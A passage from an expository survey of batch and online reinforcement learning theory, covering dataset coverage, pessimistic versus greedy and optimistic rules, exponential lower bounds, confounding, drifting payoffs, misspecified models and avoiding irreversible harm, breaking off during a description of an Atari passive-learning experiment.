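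In the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) treats the amount of data a learner needs as roughly the product of terms for coverage, problem complexity and required accuracy. A problem with only five features can therefore need an enormous dataset if the coverage coefficient is 10,000.

The coefficient depends on which policies the records must cover. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, distinguishes a strict condition, under which the records cover every possible policy, from a weaker one, under which they cover a single good policy. The strict condition is rarely realistic. In Go, almost every position can arise under some policy, so the records would have to cover nearly the whole game. Logs of human driving might meet the weaker condition, since they cover at least what competent drivers do.

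In a bandit, coverage comes down to how many results the records hold for each arm.

### The least-tried arm

Suppose a hospital has thousands of results for an established drug, enough to know its average effect precisely, and n results for a new one. Individual results vary around the true average with a standard deviation of 1, so the average of n results is typically off by about 1/√n. Now suppose the new drug is either better or worse than the old one by 1/√n. The n results look much alike in both cases, so any rule for choosing a drug will pick the worse one at least 16% of the time in one of them. Its expected loss in that case is at least 0.16/√n, and extra results for the old drug don't reduce it.

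Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proved a bound of this kind for any number of arms. They assume true averages between 0 and 1 and noise of about the size above. If n₁ is the number of results for the least-tried arm, n₂ for the next, and so on, then for every batch rule there is a problem on which its expected loss is at least

c · √(max(1, ln m) / n_m)

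where c is a fixed constant and m is whichever place in the order makes the expression largest. With a handful of arms that is usually the first place, which gives c/√n₁. The logarithm matters when many arms have few results, because the more of them there are, the likelier it is that one has been lucky.

The bound describes the worst case. A rarely sampled arm does no harm if it is bad and the learner ignores it, but the learner has very little evidence for deciding whether to ignore it.

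### Three rules for one dataset

Suppose the records cover three treatments, scored between 0 and 1, and the confidence interval extends 1/√n on either side of the average.

| Treatment | Trials | Average | Half-width | Bottom of interval | Top of interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| B | 25 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| C | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

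The pessimist compares the lower ends of the intervals and picks A. The greedy learner picks B. The optimist compares the upper ends and picks C, which has the lowest average. C would be a sensible experiment for a learner that keeps choosing, but a batch learner could not change its choice afterward.

If every true average lies inside its interval, the most that each learner can lose per round is as follows.

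| If the best treatment is | Pessimist (picks A) | Greedy (picks B) | Optimist (picks C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.33 | 0 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0 |

The greedy rule has a systematic weakness, even though its choice of B looks reasonable here. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) point out in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* that each arm's average is unbiased, so a learner that picked an arm without looking at the data would not overestimate its payoff on average. A greedy learner picks an arm because its average is high, and an arm with few results can easily have a high average by luck. In an example with ten arms and the same noise as before, nine arms truly pay 0 and have 10,000 results each, while the tenth truly pays −0.5 and has one result. The tenth has the highest average about 30% of the time, and in those cases the learner's estimate of its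 payoff averages about 0.65.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, turn this into a general inequality. The loss from trusting an estimate is at most the sum of two terms:

- how far the estimates undervalue a good option, taking whichever good option makes this smallest
- the largest overestimate of any option at all

The first term is small if at least one good policy is well estimated. The second is small only if no policy is greatly overestimated. With ten types of patient and three treatments, there are already 59,049 policies, and a hospital will have little evidence on most of them. Buckman and colleagues argue that most real problems have a great many bad policies, a few good ones and too little data, so a learner that picks the policy with the highest estimate will probably choose a bad one that looked good by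 chance. Pessimism shrinks the second term but enlarges the first, and they find that an intermediate amount is usually best. They also warn that a common shortcut, penalizing a policy simply for departing from past practice, may not find the best policy even with unlimited data.

### No rule is best everywhere

One would expect the theory to rank the three rules, with pessimism first. Xiao and colleagues found that on worst-case loss it hardly separates them. For any rule that adds or subtracts a multiple of 1/√n, up to about the width of a confidence interval, the expected loss is at most

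12 · √(ln(K/δ) / n₁)

where K is the number of arms and δ is a small number that depends on K and n₁. Apart from the constant and the logarithm, this is the same c/√n₁ that no rule can beat. It even holds for a rule that is optimistic about some arms and pessimistic about others. The reason is that any such rule errs by at most a few interval widths of the least-tried arm, and an error of about one width is unavoidable. (The constant is generous. With three arms and 1,000 results for the least-tried one, the guarantee is a loss of no more than about 0.59.)

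The rules differ a great deal on particular problems. Suppose one arm has 100 results and another has 4, the noise is as before, and the better arm pays 0.3 more. With adjustments of 1/√n, the chance of picking the worse arm is:

| | Pessimist | Greedy | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The well-tried arm is better | 8% | 28% | 58% |
| The little-tried arm is better | 58% | 28% | 8% |

With more arms, pessimism does well as long as one good arm has plenty of results. Optimism needs plenty of results for every arm that is worse than some good one, so that no bad arm is chosen because its interval is wide. This is much harder to meet. Suppose ten arms differ in payoff and five of them, picked at random, have plenty of results. Xiao and colleagues' bound for optimism can match or beat their bound for pessimism in only one of the 252 possible selections, the one made up of the five worst arms.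 Because this reasoning compares bounds rather than actual losses, they checked it with simulations. With two arms, each rule did better half the time. As the number of arms grew, pessimism did better on nearly all the problems they drew.

Doctors mostly use treatments they believe work rather than choosing at random, so real records are more likely to contain many results for a good arm. This further favours pessimism. But records can also come from a learner that got stuck. The greedy learner in the two-arm example may end with a million results for the worse arm and one for the better. A pessimistic batch learner given those records will also choose the worse arm.

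Xiao and colleagues prove that no batch learner can do as well as the best of the three rules on every problem. For any rule, there is a problem on which it loses many times as much as some other rule with a near-optimal worst case, and the factor grows without limit as data accumulate. In repeated play, something like doing best on every problem is possible, since some algorithms reach the Lai–Robbins minimum on all problems of a given type.

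No rule for choosing between two arms from a fixed dataset can do nearly as well as possible on every problem. The proof uses two problems that are identical except that the better and worse arms are swapped. Compared with a rule that favours neither arm, a rule that leans towards the first arm makes fewer mistakes when that arm is better and more when it is worse. No rule can beat the neutral one in both problems, so every rule makes many more mistakes in at least one of them than a rule that leans towards the better arm there.

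The theorem is less serious than it sounds because it concerns ratios, which can be large even when errors are very rare. In the proof's construction with 100 results per arm, one arm has an average reward of 1 and the other 0. The neutral rule picks the wrong arm about once in a trillion cases, and a rule that leans by 0.1 in the right direction errs about 1/200 as often. A hospital would not notice the difference. The losses in the table above are a better reason to care which rule a learner uses.

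### Two arguments about pessimism

Xiao and colleagues still see a reason to prefer pessimism. Their argument, a short chain of inequalities, assumes that every arm's true average lies within b of its estimate, where b can differ between arms.

1. The true payoff of the pessimist's choice is at least the bottom of that arm's interval.
2. The bottom of that interval is at least as high as the bottom of the best arm's interval, or the pessimist would have picked the best arm.
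3. The bottom of the best arm's interval is at most 2b below the best arm's true payoff, where b is the best arm's own half-width.

The pessimist therefore loses at most 2b, where b is the value for the best arm. In the three-treatment example, if A is best, the pessimist loses at most 0.06, however poor the evidence on B and C. The other two rules have no such protection. Xiao and colleagues make this precise by dividing each rule's loss by the error anyone would make in estimating the best arm's payoff, even if they knew which arm it was. For the pessimist, this ratio stays below a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the number of results, but for the other two rules it can exceed any such limit.

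The result in favor of pessimism depends on accepting a performance measure that excuses a large loss whenever the data contain little information about the best arm. It is presented as a description of when pessimism helps, and it does not prove that pessimism is the right choice in general.

In the doctoral thesis *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, Aouali (2026) compares the rules by their average loss over many problems drawn from a known prior distribution, and reaches the opposite conclusion. By that measure, the greedy rule is at least as good as every other rule, including pessimism. The greedy learner picks the arm with the highest expected payoff given the prior and the data. No other choice can do better for that dataset, so no other rule can do better on average over all datasets. In the table of two arms, if the two rows are equally likely, the greedy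 learner errs 28% of the time and the other two err 33% of the time.

However, Aouali's greedy learner combines the data with the prior instead of using raw averages, and this can make it cautious. Suppose experience with similar treatments counts as ten extra trials with an average of 0.3. The estimate for B then falls to (25 × 0.70 + 10 × 0.30)/35 = 0.59, while A stays at 0.60. The greedy learner now picks A, as the pessimist does, because under the prior a result like B's is often luck.

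The two results do not contradict each other, since one concerns a guarantee for each problem and the other an average over problems. Which one applies depends on whether the learner has a prior it can trust. Aouali's theory assumes that the prior is correct and does not establish what can be guaranteed when it is wrong, although the method still performed well in tests where the assumptions failed. A company can estimate a prior from records of thousands of past advertising campaigns. A hospital assessing the first drug of a new kind cannot estimate one this way, so the pessimist's guarantee is more useful to it.

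### Pessimism over several steps

When actions change the situation, a batch learner has to estimate both the reward for each action and the situation that follows. Jin and colleagues use backward induction with a penalty. Their method subtracts from each action's estimated value an amount that grows with the estimate's uncertainty, then uses the reduced values to estimate action values one time step earlier.

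They prove that, when the penalties are large enough to cover the errors, the total loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties that the *best* policy would meet along its way. Poor data about situations that the best policy never visits do not matter. In a problem with H steps, N recorded sequences, and payoffs and next-state probabilities that are linear in d known features, the loss is at most of the order of

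d^(3/2) · H² / √N

up to logarithmic factors, provided that the records cover the best policy. Halving this bound takes four times as many sequences. Doubling the number of steps takes sixteen times as many for the same accuracy.

The records can come from any mixture of past policies, even policies that changed in response to earlier results. This assumes that each payoff and next situation depends only on the recorded situation and action. The assumption fails if doctors acted on facts they did not write down. No single doctor needs to have followed the best policy. If one doctor managed fevers well and another managed blood pressure well, their combined records may cover a policy that neither used.

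### When even the best dataset is not enough

The bounds above come from weaknesses in the dataset, but choosing a better one does not always help. In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Zanette (2021) considers a helper who knows the kind of problem, but not which one the learner will face. The helper may record any situations and actions, as long as the list is fixed in advance. For each entry, the learner receives the exact average payoff and the exact probabilities of what happens next, as if it had infinitely many observations. Zanette proves that some problems still need a list whose length grows exponentially with the number of features.

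The construction works like a machine with 20 dials. A setting consists of 20 numbers, none negative, whose squares add up to at most 1. One setting of full length is secret. To score a setting, multiply each number by the matching number in the secret setting and add the results. The score is 1 only for the secret setting itself. The discount factor γ is 0.99, and the rules are these:

- At the start the learner may take a certain payoff of 0.5 and stop.
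- Otherwise it sets the dials in each round. The machine keeps running with probability score/γ, or for certain if the score is above γ, and if it stops, it stops for good.
- In a working machine, a score above 0.99 pays the difference between the score and 0.99. All other settings pay nothing. In a broken machine, no setting pays anything.

With the secret setting, a working machine gives a reward of 0.01 every round forever, which is worth 1 in total. So the learner should use the dials if the machine works and take the 0.5 if it is broken.

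The batch learner can work out the secret setting exactly from 20 well-chosen settings, because the score can be calculated from the chance that the machine keeps running. But it can't tell whether the machine works unless the list includes a setting within about 8 degrees of the secret one. The helper had to write the list without knowing the secret, so to be sure of including such a setting, the list would have to cover every region where the secret might lie. If it misses one, there is a working machine and a broken one that produce identical records. The learner can then only guess, with at least an even chance of losing 0.5.

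An adaptive learner, which chooses each setting after seeing the last result, can find the secret setting in 20 tries. It turns one dial at a time to 0.99 and leaves the rest at 0. Each time, the chance that the machine keeps running equals that dial's number in the secret setting. The learner then tries the secret setting to see whether the machine pays. The table gives the shortest list that Zanette's bound allows for γ = 0.99.

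| Dials | Settings on a fixed list, at least | Settings for an adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 170,000 | 11 |
| 20 | about 76 billion | 21 |

The adaptive learner's numbers also depend on exact feedback. If the learner could see only whether the machine stopped, it would need to try each of the 20 settings about 350 times to locate the secret closely enough. That is about 7,000 tries in all, still far below 76 billion.

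The underlying cause is *bootstrapping*, which means estimating the value of an action from an estimate of the value of what comes next. In a bandit, trying an arm directly reveals what it is worth. In the machine, a setting with a score of 0.5 pays nothing and keeps the machine running with probability 0.5/0.99, so

value of the setting = 0 + 0.99 × (0.5/0.99) × V = 0.5 · V

where V is the value of a machine that is still running. If V is 1, the setting is worth 0.5. If V is 0, it is worth nothing. The equation holds either way. Each record outside the paying region links one unknown value to another and fixes neither, so repeating the same settings a million times adds nothing. Standard experimental design, which would choose at most 210 distinct settings for 20 dials and repeat them, fails for this reason.

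The difficulty would disappear if the machine ran for a fixed number of rounds. The value in the last round is just the payoff, since nothing comes after it, and the learner can work backwards from there. Zanette notes that with exact feedback, d features and H rounds, d × H records are then enough.

*A Tutorial* explains why batch learning is hard using an older construction with a fixed, noisy dataset. Small errors in the estimates for the last step grow at every step back, so with d features and H steps the learner may need (d/2)^H samples, which is ten billion for 20 features and ten steps. Zanette points out that a better dataset of moderate size would solve those problems, but in the machine every list of moderate length fails.

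The theorem proves that such problems exist but does not show how common they are. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9, the rewarded region is about three times as wide, and the same bound for 20 dials requires only 34 settings on the fixed list. The gap becomes very large when rewards in the distant future count heavily and the learner has many features.

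### Conditions under which batch learning works

Che collects the known results for problems with many steps. These results combine an assumption about the learner's formula for values with an assumption about the records. The assumptions are enough if the amount of data needed grows as a power of the number of features, the number of steps and the required accuracy, and does not depend on the number of possible situations.

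| What the formula must fit | What the records cover | Form of the records | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value of every policy | Nothing in particular | Complete sequences | No |
| The value of every policy | All directions among the features | Any | No |
| The value of every policy | Every policy | Separate observations | No |
| The value of every policy | Every policy | Complete sequences | Yes |
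| All payoffs and next-state probabilities, linearly | One good policy | Complete sequences | Yes |
| The value of one policy only | That policy | Complete sequences | No |

The second row would be enough for ordinary prediction, where the data include the quantity being predicted, but it is not enough here because the learner has to build its targets from its own estimates.

The third and fourth rows differ only in the form of the records. Separate observations may include situations that no policy could reach, such as Che's example of a cleaning robot that someone has placed on a shelf. Nothing in the records marks this situation as unreachable, and it can distort the values that the learner works out for ordinary situations. Complete sequences from real policies exclude such cases.

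Another set of sufficient conditions includes *Bellman completeness*. This means that for any function the formula allows, the payoff plus the expected next value under that function also fits the formula. The condition is awkward because a richer formula may violate it where a simpler one does not. The dial machine violates it inside the paying region, which is partly why the machine is hard. Batch learning works with completeness and coverage of every policy. It also works with coverage of a single policy if the payoffs are deterministic and linear in the features.

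Che notes that when the records cover only one policy, the learner is guaranteed to do about as well as that policy. If that policy made mediocre decisions, the guarantee may therefore cover only mediocre results.

Shared structure between actions can make up for missing trials. Aouali's method uses the data on all actions to estimate each one, through common factors such as a film's genre, so the learner may have a fairly precise estimate for a film it has never recommended. In tests based on the ratings of 6,040 users for 3,952 films, the method beat the standard alternatives after sorting the films into five groups. The accuracy of the estimate for an untried film depends on how alike the films in its group are.

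Steier suggests that practitioners estimate the coverage coefficient before trying to improve on current practice. If it is below about 30, a pessimistic method is appropriate. Between 30 and 100, they should check the new policy carefully against the old records before using it. Above 100, they should wait for more data. These are rules of thumb, and the coefficient is hard to estimate because it depends on a good policy that nobody knows yet.

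A low coefficient also does not protect against a wrong formula. If the data are plentiful but the formula does not fit, the learner becomes confident in a wrong answer, and penalties for uncertainty do not help because the uncertainty is small. Poor coverage calls for new data from the missing regions, whereas a wrong formula must be replaced with a better one.

### What a little new data adds

Under the bound of Xiao and colleagues, new trials reduce the worst-case loss most when they go to the least-tried treatments. Suppose the hospital with treatments A, B and C can run 100 more trials. If it gives them all to A, as a pessimist who kept adding to the records would, the half-width of A's interval shrinks from 0.032 to 0.030, and the least-tried treatment still has four results. If it gives 60 to C and 40 to B, each has about 65 results, and the 1/√n₁ in the bound falls from 0.5 to 0.125.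 These 100 trials, a tenth as many as A already has, cut the unavoidable worst-case loss to a quarter.

In the bandit, the hospital can plan those 100 trials in advance because the counts alone show where evidence is short. When choosing what to record is part of the difficulty, as in the dial machine, the learner has to look at some results before choosing the next trial, but it does not have to do so often. Che describes an intermediate setting, *low-adaptive* learning, in which the learner changes policy only a few times and collects a large batch of data after each change. The dial machine needs one such change. The helper can fix the first 20 settings in advance and use their results to choose one more, which answers a question that billions of settings chosen beforehand might not answer.

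## Hidden causes and changing conditions

Even a very long record can mislead a learner if unrecorded reasons guided past choices, or if payoffs have changed since.

### A treatment that looks harmful

Suppose half of the patients with some disease are mild cases and half are severe.

| | Recover without treatment | Recover with treatment | Share that past doctors treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90% | 95% | 10% |
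| Severe | 30% | 50% | 90% |

In one example, a treatment helps both mildly and severely ill patients. Doctors could see who was severely ill and gave the treatment mostly to those patients, but they did not record severity. Out of 1,000 past patients, they treated 50 mild and 450 severe cases, and 54.5% of those 500 people recovered. The untreated 500 were 450 mild and 50 severe cases, and 84% of them recovered. A learner trained only on treatments and outcomes would estimate that the treatment lowers recovery by almost 30 percentage points. In fact, 72.5% of patients would recover if everyone got it and 60% if no one did.

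Good coverage does not help here. Each option has 500 results, so both confidence intervals are narrow, and the pessimistic, greedy and optimistic learners all withhold the treatment.

The greedy learner then withholds the treatment from every new patient. Half of these patients are severe cases, so only 60% recover, and the average for "no treatment" starts to fall. It is 72% after 500 new patients and about 62% after 4,500. It approaches 60% but never falls to 54.5%, the average for treatment, so the learner never treats anyone again. Under the old doctors, who gave the treatment mostly to the people who needed it most, 69% of patients recovered. A manager who follows the hospital's overall recovery rate might notice the drop from 69% to 60%, but the learner compares only the averages for treatment and no treatment.

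### What random choices add

If a coin flip determines who gets the treatment, severity can't influence the choice. About half of the patients in each group are then severe cases, and the recovery rate is 72.5% with treatment and 60% without it.

*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) argues that a learner can estimate the effect of its choices from its own data, while data from other people's choices may also reflect their reasons for making them. This holds even for the greedy learner. It can't see severity, so the patients it leaves untreated are a fair sample. Its figure of 60% for no treatment is therefore right, but it never gets an equally fair figure for the treatment.

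A learner that explores can still be misled if it pools its fair data with the old records. Suppose it picks at random for one patient in twenty, so that one in forty gets the treatment. If it adds these results to the 1,000 old ones, the treatment looks better only after about 11,000 new patients. With 100,000 old records, this takes over a million new patients because there are more misleading data to outweigh. If the learner compares only its own patients, 4,000 are enough to rank the two options correctly more than 99 times in 100, since about 100 of them will have had the treatment.

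Hidden factors can also make a drug look more effective than it is. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes doctors who prescribe an expensive drug mainly to wealthier patients, who would have recovered anyway because they eat better. Wealth is a *confounder*, a factor that affects both the choice of treatment and the result.

Without new trials, the records are consistent with a wide range of recovery rates. Nobody knows how the 500 untreated patients would have done with the treatment. Treating everyone would give a recovery rate between 27%, if none of them would have recovered, and 77%, if all of them would have. The same reasoning gives between 42% and 92% for treating no one. The two ranges overlap, so the records alone cannot show which choice is better, and more records of the same kind would not narrow the ranges. Further assumptions can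 narrow them, and *Causal Gaussian Processes for Robust Treatment Effect Evaluation with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) turns confounded records into a probability distribution over the possible effects.

### When the chooser's intention is informative

Randomizing gives the right average payoff for each option, but the average can hide which option is better in a particular case. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with a dishonest casino with two slot machines. Which machine attracts a gambler depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machine is blinking. The casino knows this, and its machines use sensors to adjust their payouts. If the gambler is sober, the machine he is about to choose pays out 10% of the time, and the other would have paid out 50% of the time. If he is drunk, the rates are 20% and 40%.

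Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on either machine. When state inspectors pay people to play a machine picked at random, both machines win 30% of the time, the legal minimum. The usual exploration algorithms did no better than choosing at random, because the two machines have the same average payout rate under random play.

The solution is to ask the gambler which machine he is about to play. He wins 15% of the time on that machine and 45% of the time on the other. In simulations of 1,000 rounds, ordinary Thompson sampling had an average regret of 150. A version that kept separate results for each intended machine had a regret of 11. A third version also used records of earlier gamblers, and its regret was 0.94. Those gamblers had followed their inclinations, so their records already gave the payoff for doing so. The learner only had to find out the payoff for going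 against an inclination.

The treatment example has the same feature, because a doctor's wish to treat someone is a sign that the patient is severely ill. Doctors treated half of past patients, and 54.5% of those patients recovered. If a trial finds that 72.5% recover when everyone is treated, the recovery rate with treatment for the other half must be 90.5%, since the average of 54.5 and 90.5 is 72.5. In the past data, 84% of that other half recovered without treatment. If a trial finds that 60% recover when no one is treated, the recovery rate without treatment for patients whom a doctor would treat must be 36%, since the average of 84 and 36 is 60.

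| | Recover without treatment | Recover with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients a doctor would treat | 36% | 54.5% |
| Patients a doctor would not treat | 84% | 90.5% |

The hospital should treat everybody. If it has doses for only half, it should give them to the patients the doctors would pick, and 69% of all patients will recover, compared with 66% if it chooses patients at random. The learner went wrong by relying on the old records alone, but the records become useful when combined with a trial, provided that doctors' habits haven't changed.

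This subtraction works only with two options, since with more there are too many unknowns. Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim (2017), in *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners*, show that a learner can estimate the remaining unknowns by recording which option a person intends to choose and then assigning one at random. In their casino with four machines, gamblers who choose for themselves win 20% of the time, and players assigned a machine at random win 40%. Whichever machine a gambler intends to play, some machine pays out 60% of the time.

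### Payoffs that drift

A greedy learner is slow to detect a decline in the arm it is playing. Suppose an arm has averaged a reward of 0.6 over 10,000 tries and then drops to 0.4, while the other arm still averages 0.5. Because the running average includes all the old results, it takes another 10,000 rounds to fall to 0.5, and the learner loses 1,000 in expected reward over that time. If the first arm instead stays at 0.6 and the neglected arm rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the learner receives no sign of the change and loses 0.2 in every round from then on. Learners that explore less and less have a milder form of the problem. After a million rounds with constant average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, UCB1 tries the worse arm only about once in 3,600 rounds, so it could be slow to discover an improvement.

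How well can any learner do when payoffs move? Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, compare the learner with someone who plays the best arm of each round, even as that arm changes. They limit the total movement by a *variation budget* V, which is the sum over all rounds of the largest change in any arm's average payoff. A rise from 0.5 to 0.8 uses up 0.3 of the budget, whether it happens overnight or over a year. With K arms and T rounds, the smallest regret that a learner can guarantee is of the order of

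(K · V)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

up to a factor that depends on the logarithm of K. With fixed payoffs that may be arbitrarily close together, the rate is √T. To halve its average loss per round, a learner therefore needs about four times as many rounds if payoffs are fixed, and eight times as many if they can drift within a fixed budget. If the budget grows in proportion to T, regret is linear whatever the learner does.

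The lower bound comes from an example designed to be difficult. It has two arms, 10,000 rounds and a variation budget of 1. The rounds are split into about 17 blocks of 585, and in each block one arm, picked at random, has an average reward 0.06 higher than the other. That gap is not much bigger than the typical error in comparing two averages of about 290 results each. By the time the learner has a fair idea which arm is better, the block is nearly over, and what it learned doesn't help in the next one.

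The learner has to decide how much to forget, because old results reduce the noise in its estimates but may no longer hold. Besbes and colleagues' method discards what it has learned at fixed intervals (about every 517 rounds in this example) and achieves the rate above. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) shows that confidence-bound learners can get the same order of regret by resetting periodically, using only recent results, or giving older results less weight. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) adds a second budget for the noise in payoffs, and its guarantee can be much better when the budgets are small.

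The best interval between restarts depends on the variation budget V, which a practitioner has to guess. In Besbes and colleagues' simulations of up to 40,000 rounds, regret grew roughly as T^0.70 when V was fixed, close to the predicted T^(2/3). When V grew as √T, regret grew as T^0.92, faster than the predicted T^0.83.

### Information that goes stale

Exploring is useless if the world changes fast enough, so a changing world does not always call for more exploration. Suppose the safe arm again gives a reward of 0.6, but the alternative is a coin that either always lands heads, for a reward of 1, or always lands tails, for a reward of 0. Both kinds are equally common, so a first toss yields 0.1 less than the safe arm on average. In each round there is some chance that somebody swaps the coin for a new one. If the first toss lands heads, the learner keeps tossing the coin until it lands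 tails. When swaps are frequent enough, the run of heads is too short on average to make up for the 0.1 lost on the first toss.

| Chance of a swap each round | Average later gain after a head | Average gain from a first toss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79 | 39.4 |
| 10% | 7 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 67% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 80% | 0 | −0.1 |

The greedy learner never tosses the coin. Never tossing is a bad mistake when the coin rarely changes, but it is the right decision when the coin changes in more than two rounds out of three.

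*Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) shows that Thompson sampling can make the opposite mistake and explore too much. In the paper's example, the safe coin pays a dollar 99% of the time, and the other coin has a 99% chance of being swapped each round. Thompson sampling guesses the second coin's current type at random, and about half the time it guesses "always heads" and tosses that coin. It earns at most 75 cents a round on average, while always choosing the safe coin earns 99 cents. In a second version, there are many unreliable coins, and only 1% of the coins in the bag always land heads. Thompson sampling almost always guesses that at least one of the unreliable coins is good, and earns at most 2 cents a round on average. A greedy learner would take the safe coin every time.

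Liu and colleagues propose *predictive sampling*, which draws an imaginary sequence of future results instead of a guess about the present. The learner then works out what it would expect from the next toss if it knew that future. If the coin will probably be replaced after that toss, even knowing the later results would reveal little about it, so the estimate stays near 0.5 and the learner keeps to the safe coin. If payoffs are fixed, predictive sampling behaves exactly like Thompson sampling. It beat Thompson sampling in every problem with changing payoffs that Liu and colleagues simulated. Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, call the algorithm brilliant but note that its guarantee depends on a quantity that Liu and colleagues bounded for only one kind of problem.

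### A seller with the wrong model

The shop owner who was stuck at a price of 3 could have escaped by trying another price for a week. But a learner who never considers the true explanation can try everything many times and still choose badly. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, study a seller with two prices who believes that demand is the same in every period. In fact, a sale today makes a sale tomorrow more likely. The following numbers fit their assumptions.

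| Chance of a sale | Price 10 | Price 14 |
|---|---|---|
| After a day without a sale | 60% | 20% |
| After a day with a sale | 90% | 80% |

A seller who knew this table would charge 10 after a day without a sale and 14 after a sale, and would earn 9.90 a day. Esponda and Pouzo's seller looks only at the average for each price. In the long run she charges 14 on five days out of six, regardless of what happened the day before. She then sells on 56% of the days at 14 and 78% of the days at 10, so both prices bring in 7.78 a day and she has no reason to prefer either. If she charged 10 more often, more days would follow a sale, 14 would look better, and she would charge it more often again. She would earn 8.57 a day by always charging 10.

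The seller tries both prices constantly, and her averages are correct for the pattern of prices she follows. More experiments of the same kind will only confirm them. She needs to ask instead whether yesterday's sale matters, and her books already contain the data to answer that. Depending on the numbers, such a seller can charge too much or too little.

Esponda and Pouzo prove a general version for learners who update by Bayes' rule. If the learner's behavior settles down, its beliefs settle on the explanation, among those it considers, that best fits what happens in the situations its own behavior brings about. In another of their examples, a worker tends to lose her job in bad times, when offers are also scarce, but she believes that offers are equally likely at all times. Because much of her searching happens in bad times, she underestimates her chances and accepts wages that are too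 low. The state of the economy is a hidden cause that affects both when she searches and what she finds, so it distorts her data even though she collected them all herself.

### Harm that cannot be undone

Exploration relies on the learner losing only one round to a bad try and being able to use the lesson afterward. A regret of 8 over 10,000 rounds is excellent if each unit is a lost sale, but the learner won't survive the first unit if each one is a fatal accident.

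*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) treats each round's payoff as the probability of avoiding disaster in that round. The learner has to maximize the product of these probabilities, so small risks compound. A risk of 1 in 1,000, taken in half of 10,000 rounds, leaves less than a 1% chance of avoiding disaster throughout. The learner may ask a mentor for help, but should need it less often over time.

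Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the learner asks its mentor for help goes to zero, then in the worst case disaster becomes almost certain as the number of rounds grows, even when the mentor's own policy is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, and the safe action in each region is unrelated to the safe action in any other. A learner that seldom asks has to guess in most regions, and the small risks from its wrong guesses add up.

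The result becomes positive if the mentor's policy comes from a family simple enough to learn by ordinary methods, and if an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The learner then follows its best guess in familiar situations and asks in unfamiliar ones. As the number of rounds grows, both the total chance of doing worse than the mentor and the share of rounds in which the learner asks go to zero. But that share can fall slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for a million rounds is about 100,000 questions if one number describes each situation, and more than 500,000 if five do. A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the approach to problems in which actions permanently change the situation and the learner must also earn a high reward.

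Exploration is dangerous without a mentor. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies a learner that explores enough to eventually act optimally in any world whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Unless some course of action brings nearly perfect rewards forever, such a learner has to keep trying everything. Every event, including the learner's own destruction, therefore either happens or eventually becomes impossible for the learner to bring about. Most theory avoids this problem by assuming that the learner can reach any situation from any other.

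### Events too rare to sample

Trying an arm often doesn't help if the outcome that matters almost never occurs. Suppose a drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient out of 20,000. If a trial gives it to 300 people, there is a 98.5% chance that none of them will have the reaction. Distinguishing a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 2 in 10,000 with reasonable confidence takes about 120,000 patients on each drug.

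Exploring less over time makes rare effects harder to learn about. Cohen and colleagues point out that a learner that explores at random with probability 1/t in round t may never learn about effects that appear only at longer and longer intervals, and that reducing exploration more slowly only shifts the problem to even rarer events.

Rare losses can mislead exploring and greedy learners alike. Suppose one arm pays 1 in almost every round but loses 20,000 in one round out of 10,000, for an average of about −1, while the other arm always pays 0. After 1,000 tries of the risky arm, about nine learners in ten have never seen the loss, so for them the arm has paid 1 every time. Trying the safe arm more often teaches them nothing about the risky one. A learner that knew how large a loss could be would have some warning, because the standard confidence interval, scaled to that range of payoffs,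 would still extend about 2,700 on either side of the observed average.

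## Experiments that compare learning algorithms

The proofs establish that learners can get stuck, but their bounds are often too loose to predict how much a learner loses in practice. Computer experiments partly fill this gap by comparing learners that differ in one respect, such as which of them chooses the actions, and measuring the resulting difference in performance.

### Two networks, one player

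In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein coupled two kittens so that both saw the same things, but only one controlled where the pair moved. Only that kitten developed adequate vision. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) adapted the experiment to neural networks that play Atari video games in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

Each network takes the screen as input and estimates the future score that would follow every possible move. The *active* network controls the game, playing the move with the highest estimate except when it occasionally makes a random move to explore. The *passive* network has the same design but different random starting weights. It trains on the same batches of the active network's experience, in the same order, and plays only when the researchers test it.

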